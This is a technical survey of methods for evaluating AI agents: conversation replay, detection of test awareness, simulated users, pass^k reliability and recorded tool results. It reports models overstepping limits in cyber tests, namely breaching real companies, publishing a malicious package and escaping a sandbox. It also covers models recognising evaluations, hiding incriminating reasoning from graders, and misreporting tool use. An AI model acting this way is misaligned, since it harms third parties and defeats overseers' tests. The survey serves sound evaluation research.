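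OpenAI has since made the method part of its release process. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two replays of GPT-5.5 conversations, one by GPT-5.5 and one by the new GPT-5.6 Sol. Flaws in the replay setup affect both, so they should largely cancel out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with a rise in sexual content from roughly 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software since making them. Without that check, outsiders cannot know how far to trust a particular forecast.

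The method now covers agents as well as chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the research behind the method, OpenAI had another language model write the tool results for such tasks.

### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

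A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To see how recognisable replay is, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole sessions and decide whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.38% of real sessions and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, including coding and maths benchmarks and tests for deception, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real sessions it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

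The team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. They found such mentions in 0.018% of real sessions and 0.007% of replayed ones. In a set of tests for scheming, where a model might secretly work against its instructions, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment evaluation 26.8% of the time.

These results strongly support testing on real conversations, but they are weaker evidence for freezing them. A conversation invented by an annotator might be easy to recognise as a test whether or not it is frozen, and OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional tests avoid this problem by using real messages. In the replayed sessions, GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had written the earlier replies, whereas in the forecasts a new model continues a conversation that an older one began.

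*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when different models write and judge a session. It first measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

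Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues then had six models judge real coding sessions that each of the six had taken part in. The identity of the model in the session explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, and every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. This effect persisted when the judges replaced the end of a session with their own words, as a tested model does in replay. After they rewrote up to nine messages, the original model's identity still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation, with no downward trend as they rewrote more.

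The judges in that experiment gave real sessions an average score of about 0.5, where 1 means a test and 0 means real use. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 mistook only about 5% of real sessions for tests. The two teams asked different questions, and one used coding sessions while the other used chat, so OpenAI's figure may not apply to agents doing other work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend measuring awareness with real sessions from the same family of models as the judge. OpenAI's forecasts meet that condition, but a tester who replays one company's recordings on another company's agent should measure how recognisable the recordings are before relying on the result.

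### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT conversations, so they can't run or check these forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

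*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This margin is wide, but the most common misbehaviours were thousands of times as frequent as the rarest, so the forecasts could still distinguish common ones from rare ones. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat data at about the rate seen in real use.

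The public data is much weaker for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work, which include lying about tools and misreporting finished tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user turns, and some are just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long sessions with tools, which would then need the same validation against private data.

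They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 flagging any response it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated safety testing, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri runs invented multi-turn scenarios aimed at serious misbehaviour, while the replayed chats were mostly short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common failings, such as agreeing to too much or making things up. If so, replay can produce the same ranking with little effort, but neither ranking is much evidence about rare and dangerous acts. An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI models. Their second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was OpenAI's o3, so it doesn't rule out this bias.

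### Rare harms and new kinds of use

The rarer a fault is, the more conversations developers must replay to find it. If a fault occurs in a share r of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With 100,000 replays, that chance is about 95% for a fault that occurs 3 times in 100,000. With a million replays, it is only about 10% for one that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI says its own experiments could detect faults only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. More computing power lets replay find rarer faults without anyone having to write new tests, but an agent that empties an account once in 10 million sessions could still do serious harm. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the uneven sample, and they think developers still need other tests aimed at rare harms.

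Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. When a new model can work for hours unattended or gains a new tool, users will ask for things that aren't in the recordings. World events and seasons also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from successive models in one series and are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. This matters more for agents than for chat, because developers keep giving agents access to new systems.

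The forecasts also depend on what the graders can detect. A made-up fact counts as fabricated only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the claim isn't true. If a later model stops writing such things down, its forecast rate will fall even if its behaviour stays the same, and the check after release won't catch the error because it uses the same graders. OpenAI already reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

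Replay also stops after one response. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That is a good reason to stop there when predicting how often ordinary chat responses go wrong, but a weaker one when the agent can act on accounts and the user can object. If an agent pays a refund twice, it gets the same grade whether or not it would notice and reverse the extra payment when the customer writes back.

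## The case for running the whole session against a simulated user

Suppose an agent has refunded order A twice and the customer writes back, "Why did I get $80? I only paid $40." A good agent would look up the order, find both refunds, and reverse the second or pass the case to a colleague, while a poor one might apologise and send another $40. Fixed-prefix replay stops before this message, and a recording contains it only if the recorded agent made the same mistake.

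The case for live simulation is that the right next message from the user depends on what the agent has just said or done. If the agent asks whether to cancel order A, the user should say yes. If it has already cancelled the order, the user should move on to the next question, and if it asks for an order number, the user should look for one. No single message written in advance fits all three cases. A tester who wants to see whether the agent asks for what it needs, recovers from mistakes and finishes the job therefore needs a simulated user that can respond to what the agent does.

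*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the difficulty lies in the conversation itself. It gave agents the same kind of phone-support problem in two forms. In one, the agent received a written summary and controlled every tool, including the settings on the customer's phone. In the other, it had to talk a simulated customer through the steps. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower with the customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Newer models do much better on these problems, but the comparison shows that an agent that can fix a fault itself may still fail to guide a customer through the repair.

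A live session can also show how much work an agent leaves to the user. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 109 programming tasks with a simulated user and counted the user's corrections, treating a hint as a fifth of an explicit correction. Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 1.38 corrections per session and solved 63% of the tasks, while MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17 and solved 40%. Across the seven models, the correlation between corrections and success rate was −0.92, so the count adds little to the ranking, but it measures the user's work, which a grade for one response can't.

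### How τ-bench plays out a conversation

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (short for tool, agent and user), the source of the shop in the refund example. Yao and colleagues hide the customer's instruction from the agent, and they also hide the agent's tool calls and their results from the model that plays the customer. The agent can read only the parts of the database that its tools return, and the customer learns only what the agent tells her.

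In one airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change her booking, she wants the agent to cancel it and book another. The session goes like this:

1. The customer's model asks to change the flight.
2. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket bought 21 hours earlier.
3. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows the agent to cancel one within 24 hours of booking. The agent explains this and offers to cancel and rebook.
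4. The customer's model reads the offer, along with the rest of the conversation, and tells the agent to cancel.
5. The agent calls the cancellation tool, and ordinary program code updates the database.
6. The two continue until the customer's model writes a stop marker. A program then compares the database with the one a correct session would have produced, and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task requires.

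A frozen test could start at step 5 and check whether the agent cancels the right booking. The full session also tests whether the agent finds the permitted alternative and gets the customer's agreement.

The tools behave consistently, so differences between runs come from the two models. The instruction therefore has to allow only one correct outcome. If it didn't specify a payment method, the customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in another, and the final databases would differ even though the agent made no mistake. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with low success rates. Some mistakes remained, and Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

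### A customer with a phone in her hand

The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk, but a caller whose phone has lost its connection also has to change settings on it. Barres and colleagues therefore gave the simulated customer a mock phone, with 15 functions that read its state and 15 that change it. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records. It can enable roaming on the customer's account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode.

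The test's state consists of the two databases and the history of the session. At each step, either the agent or the customer calls one of their own tools or sends the other a message. Only the side that called a tool sees its result. Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which several parties act on a shared world and each sees only part of it.

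This design also lets Barres and colleagues build tasks from small parts. Each part has one function that creates a fault, one or more that repair it, and one that checks the repair. For example, a program turns airplane mode on, the customer has to switch it off, and a check confirms that her phone has service. Combining these parts produced 2,285 tasks, of which they used 114. When GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had to work through the customer, they almost never completed tasks that needed more than seven actions.

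The phone also makes the simulated customer more reliable. When the agent asks what her status bar shows, the model playing her can call a function and report the answer instead of making one up. Reviewers found that the customer made a mistake in 16% of phone-support conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in the airline domain. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively. The samples were small: 50 conversations each for phone support and retail, and 100 for the airline. The domains also differ in ways other than the customer's tools, and Barres and colleagues had not yet tried adding tools to the older retail and airline domains.

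The simulated user's personality also affects the agent's score. Some tasks describe the user as a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with her phone, and others as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Agents generally did better with the administrator. When the instruction gave no personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

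### Banking, voice and current scores

Sierra, which created τ-bench, now maintains it as τ³-bench. The 2026 version has 375 tasks in four domains, according to *tau3-bench*, Harbor's page for running the test. It keeps corrected versions of the airline, retail and phone-support tasks and adds banking tasks. To help a bank customer, the agent has to search 698 documents of product details and internal procedures. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that the average banking task involves 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

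The banking tasks illustrate why the user's replies matter. A customer may mention halfway through that she has a medical emergency, which can mean that a different procedure applies. Sierra found that the strongest agents searched the documents again when the conversation changed in this way, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on what they had found.

When the banking tasks came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of them on one attempt. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, and the probability of passing a task four times out of four had risen from 9.3% to 20.6%. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, has since reported 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Some of the rise since May may come from differences between the two testers' set-ups. Leading models routinely pass more than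 80% of the tasks in the three older domains, so those domains are now less useful for telling the best agents apart.

The new version also includes spoken conversations. The simulated caller may have an accent, a noisy background and a poor connection, and the tester can set how patient she is and how readily she interrupts. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement (2026) gives success rates of 31–51% for three companies' voice agents with clean audio and no interruptions, falling to 26–38% under realistic conditions. Voice agents have improved since then. A typed transcript could not have revealed this drop, because the tasks were the same and only the way the caller spoke had changed.

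### Scripts and improvised users

The simplest simulated user is a list of messages written in advance. It costs almost nothing to run and gives every agent the same facts at the same turns, but a message may not fit the agent's previous reply.

Scripts can also make a test too easy. Chen and colleagues tested models on 200 cases from *TurnFlow*. The models passed 43.5% when fixed templates stated the facts, and 36.5% when a simulated user worked them into a conversation. The templates never left out a fact or buried it in a reply to something else. A tester checking whether an agent can follow clear instructions may prefer the script, but the higher score will not hold for less organised users.

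At the other extreme, the tester can give a language model the whole scenario and let it improvise the user's side of the conversation. τ-bench does this with a short instruction. The model can answer questions nobody foresaw and word the same request differently on each run. However, it has to keep track of its goal, decide when to reveal each fact, and judge when to stop, while writing natural replies. It may mention everything at once, abandon its goal when the agent suggests something else, or thank the agent and leave before the difficult part.

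How often this happens depends on the scenario. Mia Li needs only one request and a fallback, whereas the inventory tracker in *TurnFlow* has to grow gradually before the user asks for an impossible timeline. If the simulated user lists all the additions in the first message, the test no longer measures whether the agent notices the gradual growth.

### Fixed rules for the user's next move

Chen and colleagues built a simulated user called BRIDGE to keep such a conversation on course. Each scenario contains the user's situation and personality, the facts he can reveal, and a sequence of aims for his turns. After every reply from the tested model, BRIDGE takes three steps:

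- A language model reads the reply and records what it did, such as asking a question, meeting the current aim, or breaking one of the user's constraints.
- Fixed rules choose the user's next move. He might correct the model, supply a missing fact, point out a contradiction, add a constraint, or finish with the topic. When several moves are possible, the rules give some priority over others.
- A language model puts the chosen move into words that suit the user's personality.

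For example, the shopkeeper with the inventory tracker wants a link to his payment system. BRIDGE can name the system if one model asks which he uses, or correct another model that assumes the wrong one. The wording may vary, but BRIDGE makes the same kind of move after any two replies that have the same effect on the current aim. A tester can inspect the record to see why the simulated user made each move.

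To test whether the rules help, Chen and colleagues ran 40 scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. The first was a model that knew the whole scenario and could act freely. The second followed moves assigned in advance for every turn, and a model chose only the wording. The third was BRIDGE. All three used the same language model and talked to the same model under test. A conversation counted as faithful only if the final challenge arrived as planned, the user revealed every essential fact, and it never gave away the answer, contradicted itself or changed the premise.

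| Type of scenario | Free model | Moves assigned in advance | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements that change | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Requests that keep growing | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Constraints that conflict | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Rules that override preferences | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Details that distract from a decision | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 3 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

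The free model often ended the task early or let a side issue replace the final challenge. Assigning the moves in advance helped in some scenarios, but not when requirements changed or conflicted. The gap in favour of BRIDGE is too large to be due to chance, although Chen and colleagues designed both BRIDGE and the standard it had to meet. A free model would probably do better on simpler tasks like those in τ-bench, where reviewers found the simulated user made the task impossible in about one conversation in eight.

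Even BRIDGE failed in five of the 40 conversations, and some of its weaknesses don't appear in this count. Its first step may misread a reply, and the rules then choose the wrong move. The simulated user also follows planned aims, so it won't simulate a change of mind that the scenario doesn't allow for. Faithfulness here means that the intended test took place, which doesn't show whether real people behave like the simulated user.

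On 100 scenarios, replacing the language model that simulated the user changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%. But the top two models in the main comparison were less than one percentage point apart, so a different simulated user could easily reverse their order.

### Users rebuilt from real sessions

Inventing a scenario requires someone to imagine what the user wants. The alternative is to extract a user profile from a recorded session and have a model play that user with a new agent. The simulated user keeps the real person's goal, but its messages can differ from those in the recording.

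Wu and colleagues did this with recordings of people using programming agents. They kept only the sessions in which they could restore the original code, identify what the user wanted, and check the result, which left 109 of 11,260. The agent being tested receives the real user's first message. The simulated user then works from a list of what the real user wanted in later messages and what prompted each request. For instance, if the real user complained because the original agent had skipped the tests, the simulated user should complain only if the agent being tested skips them too.

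After each agent turn, the simulated user receives a summary of what the agent did and how the code changed. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, tell the agent to check something outside the conversation, or stay silent. By default it stays silent and keeps its remaining requests for later. This avoids the mistimed complaints of a scripted user, and the list of original requests keeps the simulated user from drifting towards a different task.

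The simulated user still leaves out parts of the original requests. Wu and colleagues measured how fully it expressed them, and it scored between 0.71 and 0.74 out of 1 for every agent. Some omissions are harmless, because a capable agent may do something before the user needs to ask. Others could lower the agent's score for missing a requirement it never received. Because the scores are so similar, the problem probably affects all seven agents about equally, so it should distort their ranking less than their absolute scores. The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent, edit files, or look at a screen, all of which matter when someone is building a web page.

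Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used profiles for a wider range of work at Arena, a company that compares AI models. Their sessions produce work such as web apps, games and design files. A profile records what the user wants to make, the constraints and preferences, the user's personality, and when the user would be satisfied. During the new session, the simulated user can read the agent's text files and see summaries of tool errors, so it can check a claim that the work is finished instead of relying on the conversation alone.

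If a user spent an hour arguing with a bad agent, their profile may wrongly describe them as someone who is never satisfied. The simulated user will then keep complaining to a new agent that has done everything right. Zhou and colleagues deliberately created this fault and others, including a user who approves broken work and one who favours a particular agent. The favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of checks they tested on the simulated users detected it. Long projects are also hard to reproduce. The new sessions stop after 30 user messages, while a tenth of the longer recorded ones had at least 65.

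One way to test a profile is to give the simulated user a better and a worse agent. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) told some agents to avoid actions to which the recorded user had objected, and told others to repeat them. A simulated user that only repeated the old complaints would have no reason to prefer the agents that avoided those actions. Those agents won 66.3% of the time, which is clearly better than chance, but in many cases the simulated user did not reward the improvement. When Kim and colleagues ranked five models as programming agents, the winner depended on how users specified and developed their requests. Testing with only one style of user might therefore lead to the wrong choice of agent for many people.

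### Repeated runs and pass^k

An agent that passes a live test once may fail the next time, because both it and the simulated user can choose different words. A shop that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same task right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this consistency, defining it as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks.

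Suppose the tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom counts all the groups of k runs that the tester could have drawn, and the top counts the groups that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 3, there are 56 possible groups of three, and 20 of them contain no failure. The estimate is 20/56, or about 0.36. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.42, but that method is too high on average when the number of runs is small.

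Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits tasks where a program can check the answers and keep the best one. The same eight runs give a pass@3 of 1, because only two runs failed and any group of three must include a success. Pass^k is the better measure for agents that act on real accounts, because a customer who has lost $40 gets no benefit from the runs that went well.

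Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials on each of two tasks has a pass^3 of about 0.36. An agent that succeeds in all 8 trials on one task and 4 of 8 on the other also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 4/56)/2, or about 0.54. The second agent is dependable on one task, so a company could let it handle that task and keep the other for people.

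Published results show the same unevenness. In the original retail domain, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them on all eight attempts, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time. Wu and colleagues ran each programming task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of single runs and passed both runs on 52% of the tasks, so about 22% of the tasks had one success and one failure. A tester who ran each of those tasks once could have recorded either result.

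Running each task more times doesn't make up for having few tasks. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-made tests, reports one run of GPT-5 on each airline task in τ²-bench. GPT-5 passed 58% of them, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. The public leaderboard, which uses four runs, gives 62.5%, a difference of less than one standard error. More runs of the same 50 tasks would give a more precise score for those tasks, but they wouldn't show how the agent would do on 50 different ones.

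### Variation from the agent and from the user

A run can fail because of the simulated user even when the agent is reliable. Three agents could each pass a task 75% of the time for different reasons. The first faces a customer who behaves the same way in every run, and it makes a mistake in a quarter of them. The second always succeeds when the customer mentions her gift card early and always fails when she mentions it late. The third never makes a mistake, but in a quarter of the runs the simulated customer contradicts her instruction and makes success impossible. All three have a true pass^3 of about 0.42, but the first two agents need fixing, while in the third case the problem is the simulated customer.

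Errors by the simulated user lower pass^k more as k grows. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made 12% of retail conversations impossible to complete. If these errors were equally likely in every run, a perfect agent would pass 88% of single runs and about 60% of sets of four. At the 6% rate they found in phone support, the limits would be 94% and 78%. The simulated user was GPT-4.1 in 2025, and a newer model may make fewer errors. Errors concentrated in a few badly written tasks would also lower pass^4 less. Still, a tester who sees a large fall between pass^1 and pass^4 should read the failed transcripts before blaming the agent.

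Setting the models' randomness to zero does not fully solve the problem. Barres and colleagues did this for both the agent and the simulated user, and repeated runs still produced different results. Removing randomness would also remove some of the variation the tester wants to study, since real customers ask for the same thing in different ways.

A better method is to save the complete state of a session and restart from it. If the tester restores the moment before the agent replies and runs it several times, the first difference between the runs must come from the agent. To study the user, the tester restores the moment before her message, generates several versions of it, and runs the agent several times after each. Let q be the agent's success rate after one version. The variance of the result then splits into two parts:

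total variance = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q between versions

Suppose the user has two equally likely replies, and the agent succeeds every time after one and half the time after the other. The average of q(1 − q) is 0.125, and the variance of q between the two replies is 0.0625. The user's choice of reply explains a third of the total variance. The other two thirds come from what happens afterwards, including the user's later messages. The tester would have to branch again at those messages to separate their effect. Branching takes many more runs than estimating pass^k, so it makes most sense for tasks whose results vary from run to run.

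### Spending runs on different user replies

Live sessions cost more than single responses because the tester pays for two models over many turns. In *TurnFlow*, an average conversation takes about 9 calls to the tested model and 17 to the models behind BRIDGE. One run of all the τ²-bench tasks cost about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated user, and the simulated user accounted for about 40% of that. Eight runs would cost about $320, much of it spent repeating the same greeting and identity check.

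*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) introduces DIVERT, a method that reuses the beginnings that sessions share. DIVERT first runs complete sessions and, before each user message, saves a snapshot of the conversation, the database, and the internal state of the agent and the simulated user. A language model then reads a finished session and picks the user message whose replacement would most change what the agent does. A separate call generates each of three alternatives that keep the user's original goal. DIVERT chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original message, restores the snapshot and continues the session with the new message. Later sessions can branch from this one in the same way.

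In one airline example, a customer wants to cancel a booking but has no proof of insurance, and the agent correctly refuses. DIVERT returns to that point and has the customer supply an insurance confirmation number. The agent accepts it and cancels the booking, although the airline's record shows no insurance. Rerunning the whole session might have taken a long time to produce that reply from the customer, because simulated users tend to be cooperative.

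Nakash and colleagues compared 12 complete runs per task with 8 complete runs and 4 branches, using GPT-OSS-120B as the agent. Averaged over the airline, retail and phone-support domains, branching raised the number of tasks with at least one failure from 78 to 81, and failures per 100,000 tokens (small units of text) from 13.6 to 16.2. When DIVERT restarted from the chosen points but let the user continue normally, it found failures in only 75 tasks. Reusing the beginnings of runs saved money, but the unusual replies uncovered failures in additional tasks.

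Branching saves a modest number of tokens in conversations of this length. In the airline domain, six complete runs per task used about 1.1 million tokens, while two complete runs with four branches used about 1.0 million. The set with branches found failures in 43 of the 50 tasks, compared with 40 for the six complete runs. Branching should help more in longer sessions whose early steps use many tokens, provided that the tester can save and restore everything the agent has changed.

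Branches can't replace independent runs in the pass^k formula. Several of them may share a beginning, and DIVERT picks replies because they are unusual, so the failure rate among branches is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would have trouble. A tester can use complete runs to estimate reliability and branches to look for new faults. When a branch exposes a fault, the tester can use its snapshot as a prefix to check whether the next version of the agent has the same fault.

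Some of the failures will be the simulated user's fault. In more than 700 airline sessions, a language-model judge found that 25% of the replacement messages and 28% of the original ones did not fit the user's purpose. DIVERT's unusual replies therefore don't seem to make the simulated user less faithful, but a tester still has to read each failed branch to see whether the agent should have been able to handle the customer's request.

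## Where tool results come from: recordings, restored environments and model-written replies

The result of an order lookup has to agree with everything that has already happened in the session, while a simulated customer can word an answer in many ways. Evaluators get tool results from a recording, a working copy of the system, or a language model. Any of these can return a false result, and the agent's response to it may then look like the agent's own mistake.

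### Why testers avoid live systems

The real system would give the most accurate results, and testers can often use it for harmless lookups. But an agent that acts on live accounts can do harm. Williams and colleagues point out that testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test should help prevent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environments.

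In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get into its fictional target and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded that company's user records and deleted an account. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's staff would install a certain Python package, which did not exist yet. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it within about an hour. One of those machines leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

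Such cases are rare. Anthropic traced the four incidents to seven runs, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The models were also running without the usual cyber safeguards and had been instructed to attack something. But telling them that the environment was a simulation did not limit what their tools could reach. Anthropic now recommends checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs while it runs, and telling the model which systems it may touch.

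Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK government test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, during which the model took unauthorised actions.

Live tools also make runs hard to compare. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester fixes how the tools respond. If a live rerun ends differently, the cause may be the agent, or the data may have changed in the meantime.

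### Looking up a recorded result

The simplest recording is a table in which each row holds a tool's name, the arguments of a call and the result. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) uses such a table. When the tested agent makes a call, the harness looks for a row with the same name and arguments and returns the stored result. This is quick, works without the original service, and gives every agent the same result for the same call.

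Two calls can mean the same thing but differ as text, for example when one gives a date as "5 December 2026" and the other as "2026-12-05". The harness therefore normalises the arguments (puts them into a standard form) before comparing them. Khatchadourian notes that the order of the fields in a call may not matter, whereas a different account number usually does, and warns against discarding fields just to get more matches. In the refund example, a rule that ignored the amount would return "refunded" for a payment of $400 as well as for one of $40.

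If no row matches, the tester needs a rule for what happens next:

- The harness can report the gap. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), it returns the marker `REPLAY_MISS`.
- It can return a standard reply for that tool. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution* does this when a call does not match any stored call in meaning.
- It can ask a language model to fill the gap. The harness in *GroupTravelBench* (2026) finds the eight most similar stored calls and gives them to a model as examples. It keeps the model's results out of the main store, so that store contains only real responses.

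*Firefly* (2026) uses a mixture of these. A language model decides whether any stored call fits the agent's call, and the agent gets an error if none does. Of the responses the agents received, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the reference solution, while in failed runs 66.8% differed from it in a major way. Agents that make the wrong calls probably fail more often, but an agent taking a valid route that nobody recorded would also receive errors and might fail because of them. The figures do not show which explanation is right, so testers should report failed runs with such errors separately instead of counting them all as the agent's failures.

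Gaps in recorded tool results are common even when the agent has not changed. Khatchadourian examined records of Claude Sonnet 4 handling 50 invented problems with financial data, three times each. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, it decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but asked for a human to step in only once.

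Changing the model makes gaps more likely. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, had two small Qwen3 models work on programming tasks and swapped one for the other partway through. When the swap came 30% of the way into the session, the new model's next command differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% when the same model continued. Gonuguntla compared the exact text of the commands, so some of the differences may be harmless, but a recording matched on exact text would still have no result for them.

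### When the recorded result is out of date

A recorded result can also match the agent's call exactly but be out of date. If the tested agent looks up order A again before it answers "Where is my refund?", the harness returns the "pending" status recorded in turn 1. The agent's history now shows a successful cancellation, but the order still appears to be open. The agent may reasonably conclude that the cancellation did not go through, and cancel again or issue the refund itself. The grader then finds a second refund and fails the agent because of a contradiction that the recording created, while a less careful agent that answers from the history without checking passes.

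One fix is to match calls by position. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the recorded calls to each tool, so that the first call gets the first result and the second gets the second. If the agent makes more calls to a tool than the recording contains, the replay stops with an error. The refund session contains two calls to `get_order_details`, one for each order, so a third call stops the test instead of returning "pending". But Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses reordered calls if the number of calls to each tool stays the same.

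Another repair is to match calls by the state of the system. The cache in *TVCACHE* (2026) compares a call together with all the calls before it, and can ignore earlier calls that change nothing. In the recording, no write came before the lookup of order A. The new lookup comes after a cancellation, so the two do not match. The table compares the methods in two situations. In the second, the agent checks order B before it looks up or cancels order A:

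| How the harness matches a call | Order A, looked up again after the cancellation | Order B, looked up before anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | "cancelled" | "delivered" |
| Name and arguments | "pending" (false) | "delivered" |
| Name and position | No record | Order A's details (false) |
| Name, arguments and earlier writes | No record | No record |

Matching on earlier writes avoids both false results, but it also rejects the recorded lookup of order B, which came after the cancellation of order A. That record is still usable because cancelling A has no effect on B. The tester could list which writes affect which reads, but that means rewriting part of the shop's logic by hand.

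None of these methods can produce the missing answer. In the recorded session, nobody looked up order A after the cancellation, so the recording contains no "cancelled" result for that tool. When *TVCACHE*'s cache has no match and no saved copy to continue from, it runs all the calls in a new sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. State can also change without any call from the agent, as when a warehouse ships an order. Chawla and Koul make an exception for tools that read a clock or a database, because the output of those tools depends on more than the recorded input.

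Recordings work well when the tester wants to change one part of a session and keep the rest fixed. Suppose the shop changes `issue_refund` to reject orders it has already refunded. To test the change, the tester can replay the agent's recorded request and run the new tool code on it. If the harness also replays the tool's recorded result, it returns "refunded" whether or not the change works, because the new code never runs.

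Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents, including one in which an agent refunded an amount equal to the order number instead of the price. Tests that ran the tool failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six. Tests that replayed every result failed both versions. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Tests that ran the tools detected 51 of them, and full replay detected none. None of the undetected changes allowed the original unsafe action. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together and used scripted replies in place of a model, so the results show that the method works on simple cases but not how many faults it would catch in a real product.

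### Rebuilding the environment

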